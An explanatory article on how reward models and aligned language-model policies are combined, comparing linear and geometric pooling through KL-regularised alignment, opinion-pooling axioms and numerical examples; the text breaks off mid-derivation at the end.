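# Combining several reward or value models into one objective

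## What is combined, and the rules for combining it

Developers who train a large language model usually want its answers to be helpful, safe, and correct. A common method is to use a separate model to score each quality. Training needs a single objective, so developers must also choose a rule for combining the scores.

The choice of rule matters most when the scores conflict. For example, a full answer may contain a dangerous step, while a refusal is safe but useless. Under one rule, the trained system will sometimes give the full answer and sometimes refuse. Under another, it will mostly give a third response that gets a passable score from both models. A third rule lets a very high score for helpfulness make up for a low one for safety.

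Long before language models existed, statisticians studied how to merge several experts' probabilities, and economists studied how to add up people's utilities. AI researchers now use rules and theorems from both fields. The terms "arithmetic" and "geometric" averaging cause confusion because they mean different things for probabilities and rewards. Under the standard training objective, an arithmetic average of rewards corresponds to a geometric average of probabilities.

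### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers usually train it on comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure: a language model writes two responses to the same prompt, human labellers pick the one they prefer, and the developers fit the reward model to a large set of such choices. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for the prompt x:

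P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Only the difference between two scores appears in the formula. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt, and subtracting 100 from the score of every response to another, would leave all the predicted choices the same. The comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. A score of 3 is neither good nor bad in itself, and it can't be compared with a 3 on another prompt. The comparisons do determine the scale, because doubling every score would change the predictions.

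Developers choose the constant by convention. Some shift the scores so that they average zero. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, subtract the score of a chosen reference response, so that zero means "as good as the reference". They also warn that any non-linear transformation of the scores will be sensitive to the constant. A useful first test of a rule for combining rewards is to shift one model's scores by a constant and see whether the result changes. If it does, the result depends on a choice that human judgements did not determine.

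### Policies and the KL penalty

Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. The second stage of training changes the policy so that its responses receive higher rewards.

If the only objective is to maximise reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that a better reward model would not prevent it, since even a perfect reward has a highest-scoring response. An imperfect reward model is also accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that moves far away from them can get high scores for bad text.

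Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference model, the policy as it stood before this stage. With π for the new policy and π₀ for the reference, the objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over responses that π produces. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log(π/π₀). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price: a large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets the reward dominate.

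This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that π\* maximizes the objective. Written in terms of π\*, the objective is β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at most zero, with equality only when π equals π\*.

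Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the aligned policy as the posterior. In this interpretation, training reweights a whole distribution of responses rather than searching for the best one. A response that the reference model makes very improbable therefore needs a very high reward to become common.

One can also run the formula backwards, as Rafailov and colleagues do:

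r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so the comparisons do not determine it. Two rewards that differ only by such a term lead to the same optimal policy. Once β and the reference model are fixed, a reward and a policy therefore carry the same information. Any rule for merging policies is also a rule for merging rewards, and vice versa, so rules that look unrelated can be compared.

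All of this concerns the exact optimum, π\*, which training only approximates. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. The identities below hold exactly for π\* and roughly for trained models.

### Three ways to pool distributions

Suppose n models give distributions P₁, …, Pₙ over the same responses, and each has a weight wᵢ, with the weights non-negative and summing to one. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average:

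P(y) = w₁P₁(y) + … + wₙPₙ(y)

A weighted average of the models' distributions is easy to sample from by picking one model at random, with probability equal to its weight, and then sampling from that model alone. For this reason, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) compare it to a random dictatorship in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*.

The geometric pool, also called the logarithmic pool, multiplies instead. Each distribution enters with its weight as an exponent, and a constant Z rescales the result:

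P(y) = P₁(y)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(y)^wₙ / Z

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, show why the rescaling is necessary. Three epidemiologists are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. The linear pool with equal weights gives 50%. The geometric mean of their probabilities is 0.438 for "gone" and 0.458 for "not gone", which do not sum to one. Dividing both by their total gives 0.489 for "gone".

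A product of experts drops the requirement that the exponents sum to one. The plain form sets every exponent to 1, multiplies the distributions and rescales the result, which gives 0.467 for the polio question. Elkin and Pettigrew call the version with any non-negative exponents multiplicative pooling. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) also allows negative exponents, so that a model that gives higher scores to worse answers can be counted in reverse. It also treats a reward model r as an expert whose distribution is proportional to exp(r). On this view, a policy aligned to a single reward is already a product of experts, with the reference model as the other factor.

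Both averages minimise a weighted sum of KL divergences between the pooled distribution P and the members Pᵢ, but they take the divergence in opposite directions. The linear pool uses KL(Pᵢ ‖ P), which becomes large when P gives almost no probability to an outcome that one member makes likely, so it avoids leaving such outcomes out. The geometric pool uses KL(P ‖ Pᵢ), which becomes large when P gives substantial probability to an outcome that one member nearly rules out, so it avoids including such outcomes.

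The two families have separate histories. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the linear pool to work by Stone in 1961, and perhaps as far back as Laplace. The literature that followed dealt with people who disagree about facts, such as a panel of climate experts or a jury. Geoffrey Hinton brought the product into machine learning with *Products of Experts* (1999), to model complicated data with several simple models, each responsible for one constraint. Data that satisfy one constraint but violate another get a low probability from the model responsible for the second, so the product gives them a low probability too. Sampling from a product is hard, as Hinton acknowledged in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*.

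A small example shows how far the rules can diverge. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Developers have aligned one policy to a helpfulness reward and another to a safety reward, and the two policies nearly reverse each other:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Safety model | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
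| Geometric pool, equal weights | 0.235 | 0.53 | 0.235 |
| Plain product | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

The linear pool leaves B at 0.20, the probability both models gave it, and splits the rest between the two extremes. The geometric pool makes B the most likely response, although neither model ranked it first. The plain product raises B's probability further.

The numbers alone don't show whether the geometric or the linear pool is more sensible, because they fit very different sets of answers. If A is a thorough answer with a dangerous step in it, C is a refusal, and B is a useful answer that leaves the step out, the geometric pool looks sensible and the linear pool looks like a coin toss between two failures. But the numbers fit equally well if A and C are both decent answers in different styles and B is a muddle that neither model rates highly.

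### Averaging rewards multiplies policies

Now suppose that the developers merge the rewards, before any policy exists. They form the weighted sum w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ and align one policy to it. To see what comes out, put the sum into the solution of the KL-penalised objective. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so

π\* ∝ π₀ × exp(r₁/β)^w₁ × … × exp(rₙ/β)^wₙ

Each exp(rᵢ/β) equals Zᵢ πᵢ/π₀, where πᵢ is the policy that alignment to rᵢ alone would produce. Substitute this, and drop the Zᵢ, which do not depend on the response. With W for the sum of the weights, the result is

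π\* ∝ π₀^(1−W) × π₁^w₁ × … × πₙ^wₙ

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo et al., 2024) derives this formula. When the weights sum to one, the exponent on the reference model is zero, leaving only the geometric pool of the separately aligned policies. Taking the arithmetic average of the rewards is therefore equivalent to taking the geometric average of the policies.

The running example confirms this with β = 1 and a reference model that makes A, B and C equally likely. The free constant lets us set each model's score for B to zero. The helpfulness rewards for A, B and C are then 1.37, 0 and −3.00, and the safety rewards are −3.00, 0 and 1.37. Their averages are −0.81, 0 and −0.81. Exponentiating and rescaling these averages gives probabilities of 0.235, 0.53 and 0.235, as in the table.

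Lee and colleagues also arrive at the geometric pool, but without a reference model. They treat the logarithm of each distribution as its utility, take a weighted sum of the utilities, then exponentiate and rescale the sum to get a distribution.

When the weights do not sum to one, the optimum depends on the reference model again. If the developers add two rewards, W is 2 and the optimum is proportional to π₁π₂/π₀, which matches the plain product of the two policies only if the reference model is uniform. Each aligned policy contains the reference model as a factor, so the plain product counts it twice, and dividing by π₀ removes the extra copy. Suppose the reference model gives B a probability of 0.6 and gives A and C 0.2 each, while the two aligned policies stay as in the table. The plain product still gives B 0.72, but adding the rewards gives it only 0.46, because both rewards lowered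 B's probability from 0.6 to 0.2.

Adding rewards and averaging them differ only in the strength of the penalty. Adding two rewards with penalty β gives the same policy as averaging them with penalty β/2. Liu and colleagues show that, for a single reward, the policy aligned with penalty β/λ is proportional to π₀^(1−λ) π^λ, where π₀ is the reference model and π is the policy aligned with penalty β. When λ is between 0 and 1, this is a geometric pool of π₀ and π. When λ is above 1, the exponent on π₀ is negative, and the formula extrapolates beyond π.

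The correspondence depends on a few conditions:

- The policies must share a β. If policy i had its own βᵢ, the geometric pool corresponds to a weighted sum in which rᵢ counts in proportion to wᵢ/βᵢ. A policy trained with a weak penalty gets more influence than its nominal weight suggests.
- They must share a reference model. If they do not, the pool behaves as though its reference were the geometric pool of theirs.
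- The probabilities are those of whole responses. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and pooling the next-token probabilities at each step only approximates pooling over complete responses.
- The penalty must be the KL penalty.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a family of penalties, aligning to a weighted sum of rewards still amounts to combining the separately aligned policies, but the formula for combining them depends on the penalty. Only the KL penalty, which turns rewards into exponentials, gives a product of powers. A squared penalty on π/π₀ − 1, averaged over the reference model's responses, gives a solution that is linear in the reward. Averaging the rewards then yields the linear pool, as long as the rewards are small enough relative to β for every response to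 keep a positive probability. Adding rewards therefore corresponds to multiplying probabilities only because developers use the KL penalty.

### Two other averages

What if the developers average the policies arithmetically? The linear pool is a policy like any other, so the backwards formula assigns it a reward. Up to a constant per prompt, that reward is

β log( w₁ exp(r₁/β)/Z₁ + … + wₙ exp(rₙ/β)/Zₙ )

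This behaves like a soft maximum. Exponentials grow fast, so the largest term dominates the sum, and a response scores well if any one model gives it a high score. A very low score from another model lowers the total little, because that term can't fall below zero. In the example, with the uniform reference and β = 1, the implied reward puts A and C 0.69 above B, whereas averaging the rewards put them 0.81 below.

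The formula needs the Zᵢ. Adding a constant to one model's scores increases its Zᵢ by the matching factor, so the two cancel. Without the Zᵢ, the shifted model would gain weight for no reason.

The choice between the two pools matters more the smaller β is, that is, the harder the developers train on the rewards. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, every policy stays near the reference, and the two pools nearly agree. Halving β in the example changes the linear pool to 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47, and the geometric pool to 0.14, 0.72 and 0.14.

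A third candidate, the geometric mean of the rewards themselves (√(r₁r₂) for two models), is easy to confuse with the geometric pool but corresponds to neither pool. For Bradley-Terry scores it also fails the test of the free constant, because its result depends on added constants that human comparisons cannot determine. With B at zero, the example contains negative scores and the mean is undefined. If both models' scores are shifted so that the lowest is zero, the aligned policy gives B a probability of 0.91. Adding ten more to every score lowers this to 0.58. Adding the ten to only the helpfulness scores instead puts C first with 0.59, although C has the lowest helpfulness score.

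The geometric mean makes more sense for scores with a true zero, such as the probability that a program passes its tests. A zero on any one objective then makes the mean zero, which may be what the developers want.

The choice between arithmetic and geometric averaging therefore makes sense only once we specify what is being averaged. Arithmetic averaging of rewards produces the same system as geometric averaging of policies. Two people who both recommend "the average" may also want systems that behave in opposite ways whenever the models conflict.

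### Four positions

People fall roughly into four camps on which rule to use. The first would average the probabilities, so that every response with substantial support from some model keeps a share in proportion to that model's weight. The second would multiply them, because a response should need support from all the models and because multiplication better fits how probabilities respond to evidence. The third would add the rewards, because rewards measure value and a sensible decision-maker trades one value against another at a constant rate. The fourth would limit such trades with a conjunctive rule, under which no amount of helpfulness makes up for a failure on safety.

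The second and third camps often end up with the same policy, as the algebra shows, but they have to justify it differently. Those who multiply probabilities have to explain why an aligned policy should be treated as an expert's opinion, and whether its probabilities are well calibrated. If they add rewards instead, they have to explain where the weights come from, and why a point on one scale is worth a fixed number of points on another.

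The fourth camp needs a level below which a response counts as having failed, which the comparisons do not supply. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use their reference response to set this level. They call a response good on a property if people would prefer it to the reference, and they aim for responses that are good on every property. If the judgements on the separate properties are independent, the probability that a response is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. Their rule therefore also adds rewards, but it first transforms each one, so that gains shrink once a response is clearly good enough.

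## The case for averaging probabilities

The linear pool is sometimes exactly right. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. A claim has a 30% chance of being true on one reading and an 80% chance on the other. If the two readings are equally likely, the claim's probability is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.55, which is the linear pool of the two figures.

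The same arithmetic applies whenever exactly one of several models fits the case and nobody knows which. Each model's weight is the probability that it fits. For example, developers might have two safety critics, each trained on a different country's laws, and not know which country a user lives in. The weighted average of the critics' probabilities is then the correct probability that an answer breaks the law where the user lives.

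The argument does not apply to models that hold separate evidence about the same case. Tammet and colleagues calculate that two reports of 0.8, based on independent evidence and an even prior, justify a probability of 0.94, while their average is still 0.8. Defenders of the linear pool therefore also make a more general argument, in which they set out conditions that any reasonable rule should meet and prove that only linear pools meet them.

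### Merging and splitting outcomes

The two policies in the earlier example disagree about A and C, but both give B a probability of 0.20. Someone who only wants to know how often the combined system will produce B can merge A and C into a single outcome, "not B". Both policies then give "not B" 0.80, and the linear and geometric pools both leave B at 0.20. But pooling the three responses before merging A and C raises B to 0.53 under the geometric pool, while the linear pool still gives 0.20.

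The axiom of marginalisation requires the same result whether one merges outcomes before or after pooling, which excludes rules like the geometric pool. Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that this axiom is equivalent to event-wise independence, which means that the pooled probability of an event (any set of outcomes, such as "A or C") may depend only on the probabilities that the models give to that event. The geometric pool breaks this condition because its rescaling constant depends on the probabilities of all the outcomes. In the example, the models disagree sharply about A and C, so the geometric means of their probabilities for those responses are small. The three means add up to only 0.38, and dividing by that total raises B from 0.20 to 0.53.

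The effect also occurs when forecasters disagree less sharply. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two forecasters who both give "no rain" a probability of one half but disagree about how heavy any rain will be. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other reverses them. Pooling the three outcomes geometrically raises the probability of "no rain" to about 0.515, even though both forecasters put it at 0.5.

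In their survey, Dietrich and List give three reasons for wanting event-wise independence. It fits the democratic idea that the group's view on an issue should come from its members' views on that issue. It also lets a panel settle the probability of one event at a time. And it prevents whoever sets the agenda from manipulating the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the list of events.

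For language models, each possible wording of an answer is a separate outcome. Suppose two policies each refuse a request half the time, always in the same words, and otherwise give the same full answer in one of two phrasings. The first policy gives the phrasings probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, and the second gives them 0.05 and 0.45, so the policies disagree only about wording. The linear pool keeps the full answer's total probability at 0.50. The geometric pool gives each phrasing a score of √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15 and the refusal a score of 0.50, so the full answer's total probability falls to 0.375 after rescaling.

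Longer answers make this worse, because each such disagreement over wording multiplies the full answer's score by 0.6. After ten independent disagreements, the answer's share in the geometric pool falls to about 0.6%, and the system refuses almost every time. Splitting an answer into paraphrases never raises its score in the geometric pool relative to the other answers, and it lowers the score whenever the models divide the answer's probability differently among the paraphrases.

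The problem arises when the reward models score wording in conflicting ways, for example when one rewards long answers and the other short ones. If each model gives two paraphrases the same score, both aligned policies keep the paraphrases' relative probabilities from their shared reference model, and splitting the answer changes nothing.

### Why only linear pools remain

The characterisation needs one more axiom, the preservation of unanimous zeros, which requires the pool to give an outcome zero probability if every model does. János Aczél and Carl Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that, with at least three outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both this axiom and event-wise independence. Dietrich and List note that unanimity preservation can replace the zeros axiom. It requires that if all the models have the same distribution, the pool has it too. This version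 suits language models better, since they seldom give any response a probability of exactly zero.

The proof starts from event-wise independence, which gives each event a function that turns the models' probabilities for it into the pooled probability. The functions for A and B must be the same. Suppose each model i gives A the probability xᵢ, B zero, and C the rest. The pool must give B zero, so "A or B" has the same pooled probability as A. If A and B are swapped, each model still gives "A or B" the probability xᵢ, so its pooled probability is unchanged, but it now equals that of B. The same function, D, therefore applies to A, B and "A or B", and the same argument extends it to the other events.

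Next, let each model i give A the probability xᵢ, B the probability yᵢ, and C the rest. Probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up, in the pool as in each model, so

D(x₁ + y₁, …, xₙ + yₙ) = D(x₁, …, xₙ) + D(y₁, …, yₙ)

This is Cauchy's functional equation. If one model's probability for an event doubles while the others stay at zero, the pooled probability must double too. Since D can never be negative, it must be proportional to each model's probability when the others are zero. Each model i therefore contributes wᵢxᵢ for some fixed weight wᵢ, and D is the sum of these contributions. The weights sum to one because the pooled probability must be 1 when every model assigns the event probability 1.

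The third outcome is essential because it absorbs the leftover probability, which lets x and y vary freely. With only two outcomes, additivity requires only that the pooled probabilities of "yes" and "no" sum to one, and the geometric pool also satisfies this condition. The theorem therefore applies to policies, which choose among many responses, but it gives no reason to prefer the linear pool for a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a program will pass its tests.

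It also prevents developers from giving each model more weight on the events it judges best, which they might want to do. Suppose they take the probability of A entirely from the helpfulness model and the probability of C entirely from the safety model. Both probabilities are 0.79, so they already add up to 1.58. An average with different weights for different events does not generally give a probability distribution.

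*Pooling operators with the marginalization property* (Genest, 1984) shows that without the zeros axiom, marginalisation also allows rules that mix in a fixed distribution Q unrelated to the models, and even rules with negative weights. For example, with a single model and three outcomes, a rule could give each outcome probability (1 − p)/2, where p is the model's probability for that outcome. The results sum to one and satisfy marginalisation, but they rank the outcomes in reverse. An outcome to which the model gives probability zero would get one half, which the zeros axiom forbids.

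### Pooling only the events that matter

Event-wise independence is least convincing for artificial combinations of events. Dietrich and List concede that there seems to be no reason for a group's probability for "snow or wind" to depend only on its members' probabilities for that combination, and not on their separate probabilities for snow and wind. The classical theorem needs such combinations because it assumes the group assigns a probability to every set of outcomes.

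Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, drop that assumption. Their agenda can be any collection of events that includes the negation of each member. For example, a committee might want to know the probabilities of a blizzard and of an interest-rate rise without considering "a blizzard or an interest-rate rise".

They prove that the rule must still be linear on many such agendas, but the weaker the logical connections between the events, the stronger the requirement to preserve agreement has to be. Their strongest requirement also covers beliefs that the members have not stated. If every member's stated probabilities are consistent with certainty about some event, the pooled probabilities must be too. Under this requirement and independence, the rule must be linear on any agenda with more than four events (not counting impossible and certain ones),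 unless the events form a single nested chain, such as "at most one degree of warming", "at most two degrees" and so on, with their negations. Three unrelated questions about a response, such as whether it is harmful, whether it is accurate and whether it is on topic, are enough, because they make six events when negations are included. Two such questions make only four, and some non-linear rules then meet both requirements.

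If the rule only has to preserve unanimous certainty about events on the agenda, the proof requires much closer logical connections between the events. It also requires a set of at least three events that are mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility.

They also apply the theory to rankings. Each member states a probability that x ranks above y, for every pair of alternatives. With three or more alternatives, only linear pools satisfy both independence and a requirement about conditional certainties, as before. Reward models fit this setting well because the Bradley-Terry formula turns their scores into such probabilities. Averaging these probabilities differs from averaging the scores. Suppose one reward model scores x 4 points above y and another scores it 1 point below. The average gap is 1.5 points, which corresponds to an 82% chance that people prefer x. The two models'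 separate predictions are 98% and 27%, which average to 63%.

Dietrich and List contrast this with Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that under similar conditions only a dictatorship can merge definite rankings of three or more alternatives. A definite ranking allows only the probabilities zero and one, but a weighted average of zeros and ones usually falls in between unless one member has all the weight. Degrees of belief can take these intermediate values, so they also allow linear pools that give weight to more than one member.

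### An argument from accuracy

Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, defends averaging without the independence axiom. Pettigrew values credences (degrees of belief) for their accuracy, so they should be high for truths and low for falsehoods. One measure of inaccuracy is the quadratic score, the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood. The argument works for any continuous measure under which each credence has a lower expected inaccuracy than any alternative, when the expectation is calculated using that credence.

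Suppose three climate scientists have credences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 in a claim about sea levels, and someone proposes 0.1 as the group's credence. All three should expect 0.2 to be more accurate than 0.1, since it is closer to what each of them believes. Pettigrew shows more generally that whenever the group's credences are not a weighted average of the members', there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate, and that no such alternative exists when they are a weighted average.

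The geometric pool always passes this test on a single yes-or-no question, because it falls between the members' credences and so is a weighted average of them. With three outcomes it can fail. In the running example, both models give B a probability of 0.20, so every weighted average does too, but the geometric pool gives it 0.53. Under the quadratic score, the expected inaccuracy of another distribution, calculated from a model's probabilities, exceeds the model's own by the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions. For either model, that sum is about 0.30 for the linear pool and 0.47 for the geometric pool, so the linear pool is the better summary by both models' standards.

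This argument does not determine the weights or require them to stay the same across cases. Pettigrew also limits it to group credences that summarise what the members think, rather than what they collectively know. For example, two historians search different archives for a pair of documents that would together prove a controversial theory. Each finds one document and doubts that the other has found anything, so both give the theory a low probability. The average of their credences is also low, which summarises their opinions correctly even though their combined evidence proves the theory.

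### A lottery between models

When the linear pool is itself the policy, it in effect picks one model at random, according to the weights, to write each response. Defenders argue that this preserves each model's share of the result. With two equally weighted models, a response that one gives a probability of 0.79 has a pooled probability of at least 0.395, whatever probability the other gives it. They also argue that it limits each model's influence, because replacing one model's distribution with any other changes the pooled probability of an event by at most that model's weight.

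The geometric pool has no such limit. Suppose the safety model lowers its probability for A from 0.01 to one in a million and moves the difference to C. A then falls from 0.40 to 0.395 in the linear pool, and from 0.235 to 0.003 in the geometric pool. The linear pool therefore limits the damage if the safety model is mistaken, but if A is dangerous, it still produces A about two times in five.

Lee and colleagues compare a linear pool to a random dictatorship. The criticism is that once the lottery picks the helpfulness model, the safety model has no effect on the response. The pool never produces a compromise between the two models, and a response that both rate as tolerable gets no advantage over one that only one model supports.

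Part of the reply is that fairness can justify a lottery. Dietrich and List hold that linear pooling can be justified procedurally, because it represents the members fairly, but not epistemically, because it does not make the best use of their information. Over many responses, each model determines a share equal to its weight, whereas in an ordinary dictatorship one model determines them all. Averaging is also natural when each member gives its probability of choosing each option, as a policy does. Dietrich and List mention a 1973 result by Intriligator that characterises a version of linear averaging for this case.

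The charge also depends on what developers do with the pooled probabilities. If two safety critics put the probability of harm at 0.05 and 0.65, the linear pool gives 0.35, and a system that blocks every response above 0.20 will block this one every time. Most of the literature on opinion pooling concerns this kind of use, where a group forms a belief and then acts on it. The outcome is random only when the pooled distribution is itself the policy. The charge is then hard to answer if one of the models is responsible for safety, because weighting the models fairly does not protect a user who receives a dangerous answer.

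### New evidence and changing weights

Another objection is that linear pools with fixed weights do not satisfy external Bayesianity, the requirement that updating on shared evidence before or after pooling gives the same result. Elkin and Pettigrew report a 1964 theorem by Madansky showing that, for two members, the results match only if one member has all the weight or the members already agree on either the probability of the evidence or the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

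They answer the objection with a story about two racegoers, Daniel and Fang, who are equally expert and start with equal weights. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. Both then learn from a newspaper that Sugar won. Daniel now has the better track record, so his opinion about today's race should count for more, but fixed weights would still count the two opinions equally.

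For example, suppose Daniel gave yesterday's win a probability of 0.9 and Fang gave it 0.1. Given that win, Daniel's probability of another win today is 0.8 and Fang's is 0.3. Averaging these updated opinions with equal weights gives 0.55. Pooling with equal weights first and then updating gives 0.75, because most of the pool's probability for yesterday's win came from Daniel. Averaging the updated opinions also gives 0.75 if Daniel's weight is 0.9 and Fang's is 0.1, since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

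Elkin and Pettigrew credit the general rule to Raiffa, who proved it in 1968. Each member's new weight is proportional to the old weight multiplied by the probability that the member gave to the evidence:

wᵢ′ = wᵢPᵢ(E) / (w₁P₁(E) + … + wₙPₙ(E))

This is Bayes' rule applied to the question of which member is right. A Bayesian who starts with a mixture of models updates the weights along with the models, so the order of averaging and updating makes no difference. The drawback is that the members' current probabilities no longer determine the pool by themselves, because the weights also depend on how well each member predicted all the earlier evidence.

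The same issue arises when a language model writes one word at a time. Suppose two models have equal weights, and one starts its response with "Here" 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. If the first word is "Here", the correct weights for choosing the second word are 0.9 and 0.1. As the text grows, the weights usually move towards a single model, so the lottery takes place over the first few words. Developers who keep the weights at one half for every word get a different distribution, in which a response can start in one model's style and end in the other's.

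Changing the weights makes sense only if they measure how likely each model is to be right. Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, counts the partly arbitrary choice of weights as a weakness of both linear and geometric pools. The mixture interpretation removes some of that arbitrariness in cases like the Cambridge question, where one meaning is intended and evidence can show which. *An interpretation of weights in linear opinion pooling* describes another Bayesian route, in which updating on an expert's stated probability leads to a linear pool under certain constraints.

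Neither account fits a helpfulness model and a safety model very well. Both qualities matter for every response, so no evidence could show that one model is right and the other wrong. The weights then represent how much control each model should have, and Bayes' rule is no reason to give more control to the model that better predicted the opening words of a response.

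## The case for multiplying probabilities

The linear pool works well when one model is right and nobody knows which, but the geometric pool works better when each model has information that the others lack. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One person looks under Bed 1, sees nothing, and gives the beds probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. Another looks under Bed 2, sees nothing, and gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The linear pool leaves Bed 3 at 49.98%, although the two searches together nearly rule out the other beds. The geometric pool with equal weights puts Bed 3 at 94.6%.

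The scores from a helpfulness model and a safety model both matter for every response, so these models are more like the two searchers than the two meanings of "Cambridge".

### Updating before or after pooling

The best-known argument for the geometric pool rests on external Bayesianity, an axiom that Madansky proposed in 1964. When all the models receive the same new evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies each Pᵢ(y) by L(y), the probability of that evidence if y is the true outcome, and rescales. The axiom requires that updating the models and then pooling them give the same result as pooling them and then updating the pool.

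The proof that geometric pools satisfy it takes two lines. Leaving out the constants, which do not depend on y, updating first and then pooling gives

(P₁L)^w₁ × … × (PₙL)^wₙ = P₁^w₁ × … × Pₙ^wₙ × L^(w₁ + … + wₙ)

When the weights sum to one, the last factor is L, so the right-hand side is the pool of the original distributions, updated once.

Korbak and colleagues interpret exp(r/β) as evidence, which turns the axiom into a statement about rewards. Suppose developers want every reward model to also reward answers that cite sources. They could add this common reward, r₀, to each reward model, align the policies again and pool them, or they could pool the existing policies and add r₀ once. The geometric pool gives the same system either way, because the average of several rewards that all include r₀ is the average of the rest plus r₀.

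In the running example, suppose the common reward doubles the weight of response A. The geometric pool then gives A a probability of 0.38 whether the developers add the reward to each model before pooling or add it afterward. The linear pool gives A a probability of 0.45 if they add it before pooling and 0.57 if they add it afterward.

A pooling rule invites manipulation if its result depends on whether the group pools opinions before or after updating on new data. Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, cite Raiffa's observation that members may try to gain influence by insisting that the group pool their opinions before an experiment's result is known. They also repeat Genest's practical point that members of an externally Bayesian group need not meet again when new data arrive. Similarly, developers who add a shared requirement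 late do not have to retrain every component.

A drawback of the axiom is that the weights can't change to reflect who forecast well. In the previous section's example, geometric pooling with equal weights combines the two racegoers' updated forecasts, 80% and 30%, into 57%, and pooling before updating gives the same result. But the result would also be 57% if Fang, rather than Daniel, had predicted yesterday's win. Faria and Smith agree with the statistician Dennis Lindley that it seems perverse to fix the weights before seeing who forecasts well. For groups that agree on which variables influence which, they propose a weaker axiom that lets the weights for one variable depend on the observed values of earlier ones.

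### Which other rules satisfy the axiom

Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain conditions, the only externally Bayesian rule is the geometric pool with non-negative weights that sum to one. The theorem concerns a continuous range of outcomes. Its main condition is that, apart from rescaling, the pooled density at each point depends only on the members' densities at that point, through a function that is the same at every point.

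Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, went further and let the function vary from point to point. The rules that remain, in Faria and Smith's summary, have the form

P(y) ∝ g(y) × P₁(y)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(y)^wₙ

where g is a fixed positive function and the weights sum to one but may be negative. The result requires a set of outcomes that can be divided into at least four parts of non-zero size. McConway had proved a version for countable sets, which is the relevant case for text. In terms of rewards, log g is a bonus that the group adds whatever the models' scores are. Requiring the pool to preserve unanimity removes it: if every model has the distribution P, the pool is proportional to gP, which equals P only when g is constant.

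Faria and Smith call the restriction to single points strong and rather arbitrary. Dietrich and List note that without it, the weights may depend on the members' distributions, as long as shared evidence cannot change the weights. Shared evidence multiplies P₁ and P₂ by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same apart from a constant. A rule could therefore, for example, set the weights according to how far the models disagree and still be externally Bayesian. For this reason, Dietrich and List concluded in 2014 that nobody had yet given the geometric pool a fully compelling axiomatic basis.

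Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019), filled much of the gap by extending the axiom to evidence that rules out some outcomes. The only rules that satisfy this stronger axiom and two mild conditions are geometric pools with weights that sum to one. The conditions are that the pool changes continuously with the members' distributions and is uniform when all of theirs are. The theorem assumes that all members give positive probability to at least one common outcome.

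### Divergence and scoring

Two other derivations don't mention evidence at all. One starts from the fact that the geometric pool minimises the weighted KL divergence from the pool to the members. Write P\* for the geometric pool and Z for the sum, over all outcomes, of the weighted geometric means before rescaling. Then for any distribution P,

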